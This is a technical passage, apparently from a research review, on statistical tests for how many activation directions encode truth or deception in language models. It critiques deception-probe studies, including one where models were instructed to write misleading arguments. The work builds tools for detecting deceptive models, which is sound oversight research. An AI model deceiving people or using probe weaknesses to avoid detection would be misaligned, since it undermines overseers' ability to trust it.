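The most direct fix is to whiten the paired differences before computing the spectrum, so that the noise has unit variance in every direction. This means multiplying each difference by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of the differences around their condition averages. A shift m then has strength mᵀΣ⁻¹m. Whitening every condition with the same Σ changes which directions exceed the noise, but not the rank of the contrast matrix.

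To see how, let 100 of the 4,096 coordinates have a noise variance of 10 and the others a variance of one. This is far milder than the concentration that Ying and colleagues report. With 500 pairs, the correct noise edge before whitening is 29.5. A shift with s = 9 can lie along either kind of coordinate:

| Where the shift lies | Before whitening (edge 29.5) | After whitening (edge 14.9) |
|---|---|---|
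| Loud coordinate, noise variance 10 | visible at 31.7 | hidden, strength 0.9 |
| Quiet coordinate, noise variance 1 | hidden | visible at 19.1 |

The shift in the quiet coordinate brings its total variance to 10, the same as an ordinary loud coordinate, so it doesn't stand out in the raw spectrum. It does stand out after whitening, but whitening also gives the 3,996 quiet coordinates as much noise as the loud ones, which hides the shift in the loud coordinate. An analyst who computes only one spectrum can therefore miss a direction that the other would show.

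Whitening also requires an estimate of Σ. With 500 pairs in 4,096 coordinates, the sample covariance is zero in at least 3,596 directions and has no inverse. A pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions, does not help. If the analyst whitens D by its own matrix DᵀD/n, all 500 nonzero eigenvalues become one, whatever the data contain. If the analyst uses only the variation within conditions, the condition averages still extend into directions where the estimated noise is zero, and any difference there looks infinitely significant.

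There are three ways around this, each with a cost:

- Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. The result has an inverse, but the whitened noise is only partly isotropic, so the Marchenko–Pastur edge no longer applies exactly.
- Projecting the data onto a few hundred principal components makes Σ easier to estimate. It also discards any label direction with little variance, as would have happened to the sixth component in Cook's wheat example.
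- Estimating Σ from many additional texts is often feasible, because running a model is cheap compared with writing labelled pairs. The extra texts must have the same kind of noise as the pairs. The covariance of ordinary web text, for instance, includes differences in topic that matched pairs remove.

Whitening followed by the isotropic edge is usable when the covariance is estimated from many times more independent examples than coordinates. With fewer examples, errors in the estimate add spread to the whitened spectrum.

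### Noise edges for unequal variances

An analyst can instead leave the data alone and correct the edge. This requires the noise variances t₁, …, t_d along the principal axes of the noise. The generalised Marchenko–Pastur law, in the form that Baik and Silverstein use, leads to a two-step calculation. First find the number u, larger than every tⱼ, for which

(1/n) Σⱼ tⱼ²/(u − tⱼ)² = 1.

The noise edge is then

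u · (1 + (1/n) Σⱼ tⱼ/(u − tⱼ)).

If every tⱼ equals σ², the first step gives u = σ²(1 + √γ), and the second gives the familiar isotropic edge, σ²(1 + √γ)². In the example with loud and quiet coordinates, u is 14.6 and the edge is 29.5. The isotropic formula gives only 18.2, even with the correct average variance of 1.22.

The number u is also the detection threshold. A real direction along one of the noise's principal axes produces an eigenvalue above the edge if its total variance, noise included, exceeds u. Substituting that total variance for u in the second formula gives the eigenvalue's position. For the shift in the loud coordinate, the total is 10 + 9 = 19, and the formula gives the 31.7 in the table. *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008) develops the theory of real directions in noise of this kind.

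This repair works even when d exceeds n, because it requires no inverse, but it does require the true noise variances tⱼ. Using the sample eigenvalues of the same 500 pairs instead would set the edge too high, because sampling has already spread them out and the calculation would count that spread twice. A much larger set of comparable texts can give better estimates of the variances.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a version that uses the measured singular values of a noise-only matrix, so sampling spread is not a problem. The deviations of paired differences from their condition averages could serve as that matrix. However, their result assumes that the real directions are randomly oriented relative to the noise. In activations, a truth direction might lie mostly in the noisier coordinates or the less noisy ones, and the table shows how much that matters.

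### Comparing scatter between and within conditions

A third approach compares the condition averages with the variation inside conditions, and allows for the error in estimating that variation. Suppose there are K conditions of q pairs each, with average differences δ̂ₖ. Define

B = q Σₖ δ̂ₖδ̂ₖᵀ,

and let A be the sum of (x − δ̂ₖ)(x − δ̂ₖ)ᵀ over all paired differences x, each compared with the average of its own condition. B measures how far the condition averages are from zero, and A measures the noise. If truth has no effect in any condition, both contain only noise with the same covariance Σ. Roy's largest root, named after the statistician S. N. Roy, is the largest eigenvalue of (A + B)⁻¹B. It is always between zero and one, and high values indicate that at least one direction separates true from false.

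With Gaussian noise, the distribution of this root under the null hypothesis does not depend on Σ, so the analyst doesn't need to whiten the data. The Wachter law describes the whole noise spectrum of (A + B)⁻¹B, as the Marchenko–Pastur law does for a single covariance matrix. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, gives an accurate approximation for its upper edge. With N = Kq pairs in total, let α and β be the angles for which

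sin²(α/2) = (min(d, K) − ½)/(N − 1),

sin²(β/2) = (max(d, K) − ½)/(N − 1).

The edge is sin²((α + β)/2). Johnstone also shows that the logit of the root r, log(r/(1 − r)), has approximately Tracy–Widom fluctuations around the logit of the edge, and gives their scale.

The test requires N − K, the degrees of freedom in A, to be at least d, the number of coordinates. The earlier design with 64 conditions of 60 pairs has 3,840 pairs and 3,776 degrees of freedom, slightly too few for 4,096 coordinates. With 80 pairs per condition, the test becomes possible but weak. Noise alone can make the variance of the scaled condition averages about 586 times the estimated variance within conditions, in the direction where this ratio is largest. If Σ were known exactly, the ratio would reach only 81. It is larger when Σ is estimated because A badly underestimates the noise in some directions when N − K is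 only slightly larger than d.

Reducing the data to 500 coordinates makes the test much more practical. With the original 60 pairs per condition, the edge is at a ratio of 17.4 (compared with 14.4 for a known Σ), and the 95% limit is 17.8. The researcher should choose the 500 coordinates using other texts, because choosing those that best separate the labels would invalidate the null distribution.

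Roy's largest root is therefore best suited to small models, or to activations reduced to a few hundred coordinates, with several times as many independent pairs as coordinates. It also assumes Gaussian noise with the same covariance in every condition, which can fail if, for example, negated statements vary more than affirmative ones. A significant result establishes only the first direction, so the analyst must still test the remaining eigenvalues. *Roy's Largest Root Test Under Rank-One Alternatives* (Johnstone and Nadler) approximates the distribution of the root when exactly one real direction is present, which is useful for planning a study.

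Many probing datasets have fewer pairs than coordinates, an unknown noise covariance, and conditions that differ in how much they vary. None of these formulas gives a dependable edge for such data, so the researcher has to build the null spectrum by resampling the data.

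## Parallel analysis adapted to probe data

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to estimate how large a dataset's eigenvalues would be if the data were pure noise. The analyst simulates random data with the same number of rows and columns as the real data and the same variances, but no correlations between columns. The first real component counts if its eigenvalue exceeds what the simulated first eigenvalues typically reach. The analyst then compares the second real eigenvalue with the simulated second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first component that doesn't exceed its threshold. Horn used the average of the simulated values as the threshold, and later versions usually use a high percentile such as the 95th.

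In 1992, Buja and Eyuboglu replaced the simulations with permutations. They shuffled the entries of each column separately, which keeps every column's distribution but breaks the links between columns. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* treats this as the standard version. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies such a permutation test to the benchmark scores of AI models. With nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep it because it is above one, but shuffled data gave a value above 1.92 in 5% of cases, so parallel analysis rejects it.

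Dobriban proved that column permutation selects the components clearly above the noise and leaves out those clearly below it. The proof requires many columns, components that each involve many columns, and noise that is independent across columns, but activations violate the last condition.

### How strong components hide weak ones

*Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) removes the randomness from the procedure, so repeated runs on the same data give the same answer. The method puts the variance of each column into the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the noise edge directly. In the paper's tests, this was 10 to 15 times faster than using 20 permutations.

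Both versions can miss a weak component when another is much stronger, a problem Dobriban calls shadowing. A very strong component adds to the variance of every column it involves. Shuffling breaks up the component but leaves that variance in place, so the analyst counts it as noise and sets the limit too high. In simulations with two components, Dobriban and Owen's method began to miss the weaker one when the other was about five times as strong.

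Shadowing matters for probes because the truth direction often accounts for little of the variance in raw activations. Poulis and colleagues measured this at layer 25 for eight tasks. On four of them, the truth direction accounted for about 1% of the variance or less, while a single perpendicular direction accounted for 28% to 43%.

Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation, which subtracts each accepted component from the data before computing the limit for the next. This worked in their simulations, although the count became more variable. On real genetic data from 1,043 people it failed completely. Each subtraction lowered the limit, which let in another component, and the process continued until nothing was left:

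| Method | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Column permutation | 212 |
| Deterministic version | 122 |
| Deflated version | 1,042 |
| Deflated version with a higher threshold | 4 |

The last method accepts a component only if the data determine its direction well enough for subtracting it to help. Dobriban and Owen consider four components a cautious answer, because the next four also showed visible structure. Answers for one dataset ranged from 4 to 1,042 components, depending on the choice of null.

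### Random sign flips

Column permutation also fails when some rows are noisier than others. Shuffling a column spreads its noise evenly over all the rows, which lowers the noise's leading singular values. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* demonstrates this with a matrix that contains one real component and noise of uneven strength. Column permutation kept eleven components, while randomly flipping the sign of each entry kept one, because flipping signs preserves the size of every entry and therefore where the noise is stronger or weaker.

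Signflip parallel analysis also comes with an error bound. Suppose the analyst makes T flipped copies and uses the q-quantile of their singular values as the limit. If the data contain no real component, and the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of keeping one anyway is at most

1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 19 copies and the largest value as the limit (q = 1), the bound is 5%. It holds for any sample size, unlike the random-matrix formulas.

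The analyst must also choose whether to compare the k-th real value with the k-th values of the copies (the pairwise rule) or with the copies' largest values (the stricter upper-edge rule). On 5,000 quasar spectra, column permutation kept 133 components under the pairwise rule and one under the upper-edge rule, while sign flips kept four and two, respectively.

### Heavy-tailed data

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, posted October 2026) addresses noise with frequent extreme values. Its method, Rank PA, replaces each entry with its rank within its column, so an extreme value counts for no more than the top rank. It then applies column permutation to the ranks.

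In simulations with 2,000 rows, 400 columns, and 12 or 24 weak components in heavy-tailed noise, Rank PA found the right number every time, while ordinary permutation, sign flips, and the deterministic and deflated versions never did. When all the components were strong, ordinary permutation did as well as Rank PA. When strong and weak components were mixed, ordinary permutation always failed, and Rank PA usually succeeded but never found the right number in two of the eight settings. Jha also reports almost no correct counts for sign flips in ordinary Gaussian noise. This is hard to reconcile with the good results in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, which mostly tested a single component. The discrepancy may reflect differences in settings or code.

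Rank PA suits paired differences poorly. If truth shifts every pair by the same vector, it adds a constant to each column, which does not change the ranks. Rank PA would therefore discard the shift that a truth probe detects. For non-Gaussian noise, the theory behind rank PA also assumes that the noise columns are independent.

### Why these nulls fail on activations

Column permutation and entrywise sign flips both destroy correlations between coordinates, including correlations in the noise. Column permutation would work well in the earlier example of 500 pairs, where the noise was confined to 100 of the 4,096 coordinates, because each column keeps its own variance.

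If the space is rotated so that each of the hundred noisy directions spreads over all 4,096 coordinates, the eigenvalues stay the same, but every coordinate now has a variance of about one. Shuffled or sign-flipped copies then look like isotropic noise, so the test, like the isotropic formula, wrongly accepts nearly all of the noisy directions as real.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much column shuffling changes real activations at the last token before the model's reply, where the study looked for the decision to refuse a request. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the participation ratio was 14.7, which was 6.6% of its value after each column was shuffled. This percentage was between 4% and 8.4% in all four models tested. Some of this concentration of variance may come from the refusal signal rather than noise,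 and matched pairs would remove some of it. Still, the shuffled null is a poor model of the noise because it spreads the variance over more than ten times as many directions.

Column permutation has another flaw when the shift is the same in every pair. If truth adds the vector m to every paired difference, every entry in column j includes mⱼ. Shuffling the column leaves mⱼ in every row, so the null copies contain the truth direction too, and the test cannot detect it. Centring the columns first would remove the direction from the real data as well.

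A variant of signflip parallel analysis is better suited to probe data because it flips dependent entries together, as a block. In simulations with correlated noise, it was the only method that found the right number of components at every level of correlation. For activations, the natural block is the whole paired-difference vector, because flipping all its coordinates together preserves the correlations between them. As shown earlier, though, these flips change the spectrum only if the analyst first averages the rows within each condition.

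### What published studies have done

No published study of truth or deception probes appears to have counted directions with parallel analysis. Several have used related nulls to test a single direction:

- *SteerCheck* (2026) audits steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. One of its nulls flips whole paired differences at random and averages them.
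- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same kind of flip, with 10,000 draws, to test whether an average paired difference is larger than chance would produce.
- *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests a probe for recognising deception against shuffled labels and against 100 random directions. The null was wide because a few components dominated the activations, and the largest of them tracked the length of the response.

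The closest published match to a test for a second direction comes from a study of game playing. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of 12 language models at 50 card games and asked how many components explained the differences. They resampled the matches to estimate the error in these strengths. To test the first component, they compared the matrix of estimated strengths with matrices that contained only this error and each model's average strength. The first component explained 38% of the variance in the real matrix, above the 95% limit of 33% from the comparison matrices.

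To test for a second pattern, they added the estimation error to the best one-component fit and recomputed the second component. The real second component explained 16% of the variance, below the 18% limit, so they kept only one component. They note that with 50 games, the test may miss weaker patterns.

### An algorithm for the contrast matrix

The following algorithm combines parts of these statistical methods to estimate the contrast dimension across K conditions. It is not an established procedure for probes, and its behaviour on real activations is unknown.

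1. **Build the matrix.** For each condition k with nₖ pairs, average the paired differences and multiply the average by √nₖ. These vectors are the rows of a K × d matrix Z.
2. **Test for any signal.** Give every pair a random sign, multiply its whole difference vector by that sign, and rebuild Z. Record the largest singular value and repeat 999 times. If b of the 999 values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. Continue if it is 0.05 or less.
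3. **Test for more than r directions, starting with r = 1.** Keep the top r components of Z and discard the rest. In each condition, subtract the average difference from every pair to get residuals. Flip half of the residuals, chosen at random, add them all up, and divide by √nₖ. Add the result to row k of the fit and record the (r + 1)th singular value. Repeat 999 times and compute the p-value as before.
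4. **Stop at the first failure.** If the test for more than r directions fails, the count is r. Otherwise increase r by one and return to step 3.
5. **Repeat on splits of the data**, and **plant a direction of known size** to see what the test could have missed.

Multiplying each row by √nₖ equalises the noise across rows without changing the matrix's rank. The average of 20 pairs has five times the noise variance of the average of 100, so without this scaling the smallest condition could produce the leading component by chance.

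Step 2 assumes that, if the label had no effect, each paired difference would be as likely as its negative. The error bound for sign flips then applies to whole vectors, even if coordinates are correlated or noise differs between conditions. *SteerCheck* warns that sign-flipped averages can still point partly along the real direction. The random signs rarely balance exactly, so some of the signal stays in the null. The remaining signal's squared length averages 1/nₖ of its value in the real row, so it has little effect unless conditions are very small.

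Step 3 avoids this by flipping the signs of exactly half the residuals in each condition, which requires an even number of pairs per condition. If the signs were drawn independently instead, the null singular values would be too low on average, because residuals sum to zero within each condition and their variance is therefore too small by a factor of (nₖ − 1)/nₖ. With 10 pairs, they would be about 5% too low. They would also vary too much from draw to draw. With balanced signs, the flipped sums have the same covariance as the noise in the real row.

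The stopping rule limits overcounting without any correction for multiple tests. The algorithm reports too many directions only if it wrongly passes the test at the true count, which happens about 5% of the time.

#### Pairs that share facts

The crossed design described earlier uses the same facts in several conditions, so all the differences that come from one fact should receive the same sign. Suppose that "Paris is in France" appears in four conditions, and that whatever is unusual about Paris affects all four rows of Z. If the noise in different rows has a correlation of 0.2, the largest squared singular value of the noise is about 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the value for independent rows. Independent sign flips would remove this correlation and set the limit too low. Shadarevian and colleagues similarly resample linked matches together.

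#### Coordinates that dominate the noise

Keeping the real correlations can also make a test too weak. Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate accounted for 59% of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions drawn to match such a covariance nearly all point along that coordinate. In Qwen, they overlapped so strongly with the subspace under study that almost no real direction could have stood out from them.

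Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corrects this problem. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the standard deviations from a matched sample of activations, and the rescaling raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. For the contrast matrix, the standard deviations can come from the residuals within conditions. As with whitening, every row must use the same scaling.

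### An example with four conditions

Suppose there are four conditions and 1,000 coordinates, and the noise in each paired difference has unit variance in every coordinate. Truth shifts every pair by 3 along a shared direction. It also shifts each pair by 1 along a perpendicular polarity direction, with a positive sign in two conditions and a negative sign in the other two, so the contrast dimension is two.

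The largest singular value of a 4 × 1,000 noise matrix is close to √1,000 + √4 = 33.6. With n pairs per condition and no noise, the two singular values of Z would be 3√(4n) and √(4n). If s is one of these values and lies well above the detection threshold, the value measured with noise is approximately

√((s² + 4)(s² + 1,000)/s²).

| Pairs per condition | First singular value | Second singular value | Directions found |
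|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.1 | about 33 | 1 |
| 50 | 53.0 | 35.0 | usually 2 |
| 250 | 100.0 | 44.8 | 2 |

Random variation moves the limits only slightly. About 95% of noise matrices of this size have a largest singular value below 34.0, by Johnstone's approximation. The limit for the second direction is about 33.8 once the first is in the fit. The signal remaining in the sign-flipped data raises the first limit by less than one unit.

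With 10 pairs per condition, the algorithm detects the shared direction and then stops, because the sample is too small to detect the other. With 250 pairs, both directions easily exceed their limits. Even then, the second direction would not be detectable from the individual paired differences. With 1,000 pairs in 1,000 coordinates, a direction of length 1 lies exactly at the detection threshold for the spectrum of those differences.

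These results would change if an additional coordinate held 59% of the total noise variance, as in Qwen's raw activations. The 95% limit for the first singular value would rise from 34 to about 121. Even with 250 pairs per condition, the algorithm would usually detect no signal unless the analyst rescaled the coordinates first.

### Fitting and testing on the same data

Step 3 uses the same data to choose the r directions and to test for an additional one. The top components of Z contain noise as well as signal, so the fit makes the accepted directions look stronger than they are. With 10 pairs per condition, the shared direction alone would give a singular value of 19.0, but the fitted value is 37.1.

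This makes the test slightly cautious. The next singular value depends mainly on the noise in the K − r dimensions of Z that the fit does not use. A real direction of modest strength mixes with that noise and lowers the next value a little. The fitted direction, whose strength is overstated, lowers it less, so the null values are slightly too high. In the 10-pair example, they are too high by only about 0.03, while they vary by about 0.5 from draw to draw. The bias is larger when an accepted direction barely clears its limit.

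Splitting the data to avoid this problem can create a false second direction. The researcher would estimate the first direction on one half, project it out of the other half, and test what remains. Because the estimate is imperfect, the projection leaves part of the first direction behind. In the example with 250 pairs per condition, each half has 125, and the estimated direction has a squared cosine of about 0.82 with the true one. The projection therefore leaves about 18% of the shared shift's squared length, or 9 × 0.18 ≈ 1.6, which is more than the squared length of the real polarity direction.

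Splits are more useful for checking a result. The researcher divides the facts into two halves, runs the whole algorithm on each, and compares the counts. A lower count in the halves may only reflect the smaller samples. A more sensitive check is possible if the researcher knows the suspected pattern in advance. For polarity, the researcher takes each half separately and subtracts the average row of the two negated conditions from the average row of the two affirmative ones, then computes the dot product of the two resulting vectors. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the dot product averages zero if polarity makes no difference. In the example with 125 pairs per half, the dot product would be about 11 times its standard deviation. With 5 pairs per half, it would be about 0.6 times, too little to confirm a polarity effect.

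### Planting a direction of known size

A count of one is informative only if the test could have found a second direction. To check this, the researcher starts with null data from step 3 that contain one fitted direction, chooses a unit vector q and a length a, and adds aq to the average difference in half the conditions and −aq in the others. The researcher runs the test on many such datasets and finds the smallest a that the test detects in, say, 80% of them.

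In the example, that length is about 2 with 10 pairs per condition and about 0.4 with 250. The study with 10 pairs could therefore report one direction and add that it would probably have missed a second one shorter than 2. The true polarity direction has length 1, which is shorter than that.

The result depends on where the researcher plants the direction, so the check should include both noisy and quiet directions (see the earlier comparison of loud and quiet coordinates). It also depends on the pattern across conditions. A direction that appears in only one of the four conditions, as it might for a single type of lie, has to be more than twice as long to be detected as often.

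Reblitz-Richardson describes a case in which a check of this kind exposed a faulty test. The study tested whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lay within a subspace of moral concepts. At the last token before the reply, known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47 for overlap with that subspace, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. The test could not distinguish even known moral directions from random ones at that token, so a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that refusal lay outside the subspace.

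## Why removal rounds and component sweeps overcount

Some of the largest published counts of truth and deception directions come from methods simpler than parallel analysis. One method removes a probe's direction, trains another probe, and counts the rounds until no probe works. Another builds components from the labels one at a time and picks the number with the best accuracy. Both can return several or even dozens of dimensions for a concept that needs only one.

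### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats a short cycle:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, and call its weight vector w.
2. Set u = w/‖w‖ and replace every activation x with x − (x·u)u. The classifier now gives the same output for every text.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. Its weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
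4. Continue until no classifier beats guessing the more common label, or for a fixed number of rounds.

With a yes/no label, each round of INLP removes one dimension. *Null It Out* used INLP to remove unwanted information such as gender, and the number of rounds hardly matters for that purpose. But the paper also concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span gender in word embeddings. Ten rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

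The labels in this experiment came from a single direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". The researchers labelled the 7,500 words furthest along this direction as male and the 7,500 furthest the other way as female. One coordinate therefore determines a word's label, so the discriminative dimension is one by construction. Even so, when Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment, INLP needed 14 rounds, compared with one for their mean projection.

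INLP made the embeddings agree better with human judgements of word similarity, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when little gender information was left. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised the correlation almost as much, to 0.478 on average, so the gain came mostly from dropping dimensions in general.

INLP can also remove far more dimensions than necessary when a label has many values. In the part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations without fully erasing the label, although removing 17 was enough to erase it.

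### From 20 to nearly 100 deception directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied INLP to deception. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and reduced each to two options. A model then wrote a short persuasive argument for one option, under instructions that let it put persuasion above accuracy. Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive. Another model filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions.

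Boxo and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and with two DeepSeek reasoning models at 1.5 and 7 billion. Each probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token. Accuracy was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models, and about 90% in the 7B DeepSeek model.

Boxo and colleagues then ran INLP until accuracy reached chance, which took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. They conclude that the models have many directions that encode deception, and expect more capable models to have more. They report no comparison with shuffled labels or simulated data.

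The experiment is good evidence that a linear probe can tell these arguments apart, even after one probe's direction has been removed. It gives much weaker support for inferring the number of directions from the number of removal rounds. The paper acknowledges that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception, but the count would be unreliable even with perfect labels.

### One direction that takes two rounds

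Suppose true and false statements form two Gaussian clusters whose means differ by δ = (2, 2). Both clusters have the same covariance Σ, with independent noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best direction for separating them is Σ⁻¹δ = (2, 0.5), which gives the less noisy coordinate four times as much weight. Along this direction the means are √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.94. Because the clusters have the same covariance, this one direction contains all the information about the label.

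INLP now projects out (2, 0.5), leaving only the perpendicular direction (−1, 4). Along it, the means differ by 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of √65 = 8.06, so the means are 0.74 standard deviations apart and a new probe has an AUC of 0.70. INLP would count two directions because the second probe also predicts the label. But a classifier that uses both readings still has an AUC of 0.94, because the second reading adds nothing once the first is known.

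As in the earlier example with correlated noise, a probe still works after the first round only because the removed direction, (2, 0.5), is not parallel to δ. By the LEACE theorem, removing δ itself would have left an AUC of 0.50.

Regularisation changes the result too. Most probes include a penalty on large weights, and as the penalty grows, the probe's direction turns from Σ⁻¹δ towards δ. With a penalty of strength μ on a least-squares probe, the direction is (Σ + μI)⁻¹δ:

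| Penalty | Direction | AUC of first probe | AUC of second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| μ = 4 | (8, 5) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Very strong | (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The most accurate first probe leaves the most class signal behind when its direction is removed, and the least accurate one gives the correct count. The type of classifier also matters. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a support vector machine sets its direction mainly by the points at the edges of the two clusters. Points inside the clusters strongly influence the class means but barely affect the classifier, so its direction can differ from the direction of δ even when the noise is equal in all directions.

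### Why the rounds can run into the dozens

The example extends to any number of coordinates. If each round removes the best direction for Gaussian classes with noise covariance Σ, the first k rounds remove the space spanned by Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ. The label becomes unreadable once that space contains δ. This takes as many rounds as there are distinct noise variances among the principal axes along which δ has a component.

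In real activations, nearly every axis has a different variance, so with unlimited data INLP could continue for thousands of rounds on a concept with one discriminative dimension. In practice, researchers stop when they can no longer distinguish the remaining accuracy from chance, so the count depends on the size of the test set and the threshold for "chance".

A limited training sample adds rounds even when the noise is equal in every direction, which makes δ the best direction. Let δ have length 3 in a space of 4,096 coordinates, with noise variance 1 in each coordinate. Each round estimates the class-mean difference from a fresh sample of 500 true and 500 false texts, then projects out the estimate. Noise adds about τ = 2 × 4,096/500 = 16.4 to the estimate's squared length, so the estimate points well away from δ, and projecting it out removes only part of δ. If the remaining part has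 squared length s before a round, its squared length afterwards is 1/(1/s + 1/τ).

The first probe has a held-out AUC of 0.90, the second 0.81 and the eleventh 0.59. The AUC drops below 0.55 only after 21 rounds, although the concept is a shift in a single direction. With ten times as many texts, the same drop takes 7 rounds.

Wider activations also raise the number of rounds. With 500 texts per class, the same calculation gives 15 rounds for 2,048 coordinates and 23 for 5,120, the widths of Qwen 3B and Qwen 14B. Boxo and colleagues found a much larger increase, so width alone does not explain their trend. The first probes on their larger models were also more accurate, which leaves more for later rounds to remove. Differences in noise covariance between the models could also contribute to the trend.

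INLP normally reuses one training set instead of drawing fresh samples, which makes the outcome depend even more on the classifier. If the classifier's direction were exactly the training set's mean difference, INLP would stop after one round even though new texts would still carry the label, so a low count can be as misleading as a high one.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) comes from chemistry, where researchers use it to predict a quantity from many correlated measurements. For a yes/no label coded as 0 and 1, it works as follows:

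1. Centre the activations and compute the covariance of each coordinate with the label. The resulting vector is proportional to δ, so the first component is the class-mean difference.
2. Score every text along this vector, then subtract from each coordinate the part that the score predicts.
3. Repeat on what is left. Each new score is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
4. Predict the label from the first L scores.

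A sweep repeats the last step for different values of L and reports the one with the best held-out accuracy.

Del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023), in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, prove that PLS regression with L components is ordinary least squares with the weight vector confined to the space spanned by δ, Σδ, Σ²δ, …, Σᴸ⁻¹δ. Here Σ is the covariance of all the data, but the within-class covariance gives the same space. As L grows, the weight vector approaches the unrestricted least-squares solution, which is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ for a yes/no label. It reaches that solution once L equals the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ. *PLS* (2014) notes that only the eigenvalues of axes related to the response count toward this number.

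The extra components are thus steps towards one direction. In the example with variances 1 and 4, the first component is δ = (2, 2), with an AUC of 0.90. The best direction is

Σ⁻¹δ = (5δ − Σδ)/4 = (2, 0.5),

so it takes two components to reach the AUC of 0.94. A third noise level adds a third component. If the variances are 1, 4 and 16 and δ = (2, 2, 2), then with unlimited data the two methods give these AUCs:

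| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, new probe in this round | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| PLS, probe on this many components | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Both methods would count three dimensions, although the discriminative dimension is one. Adding a thousand coordinates of independent noise, each with the same average for true and false statements, would not change either row.

With limited data, accuracy also falls after its peak. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, study regression in which the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of examples. Although the response in their model depends on a single weight vector plus noise, PLS error first decreases with the number of components and then rises towards the error of ordinary least squares. PLS chooses its weights by their training error, which in such high dimensions is a poor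 guide to error on new data. Accuracy peaks where another component would add more estimation error than it removes.

### Two to eight components in eleven models

Cho and colleagues ran a PLS sweep on TruthfulQA in 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, and tested the probes on held-out questions. The best number of components was two for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, eight for Qwen2-1.5B, and three to five for the other eight models. Beyond that number, accuracy declined in all 11 models, though only slightly in the largest, where the AUC fell from 0.951 with two components to 0.939 with 32.

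Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies a subspace of two to eight dimensions. They put particular weight on the decline as more components are added. If the signal were spread over many directions, they argue, extra components would at worst make no difference, so the decline shows that the extra directions carry variance unrelated to correctness. They do not claim to know what the individual dimensions represent.

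The mathematics of PLS suggests a different explanation. The number of components at the peak may measure how far the data allow a probe to move from δ towards Σ⁻¹δ, and the decline after the peak is the one Lu and colleagues describe for a single weight vector. Cho and colleagues had between 640 and 1,280 examples per dataset and at least 768 coordinates, so estimation error would be large. Several of their own results fit this explanation, but it is an inference from the mathematics, and only a simulation matched to their data could confirm it.

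The clearest evidence of overcounting comes from a test by Cho and colleagues on nine models. They computed the mean correct answer and the mean incorrect answer in the eight-component space, then classified each answer by which mean was closer. The AUC was within 0.02 of a trained linear probe's. The boundary between the two classes is a flat surface halfway between the means, so the classification depends on a single direction in the eight-dimensional space.

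Class means also worked without PLS, giving AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91 in the full space after each coordinate was scaled to equal variance. PLS raised the AUC by 0.057 on average, about as much as the second component does in the two-coordinate example. Correcting for correlated or unequal noise could produce a gain of this size even if correctness occupied only one dimension.

If the classes differed in more than their means, a classifier that gives each class its own covariance should do better than logistic regression. In Qwen2-7B, such a classifier had an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.910 for logistic regression. The standard deviation across test folds was about 0.04, so the difference is little evidence for a second dimension. Splitting each class into two or three clusters made the results worse.

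Cho and colleagues also note that PLS with five components beat linear discriminant analysis by 7 to 22 points, and that discriminant analysis can return only one direction for a yes/no label. But a linear probe on five components also uses only one direction, a weighted sum of the five, and even a single PLS component beat discriminant analysis in every model. The gap is more likely because discriminant analysis has to invert a covariance matrix that it cannot estimate well from so few examples.

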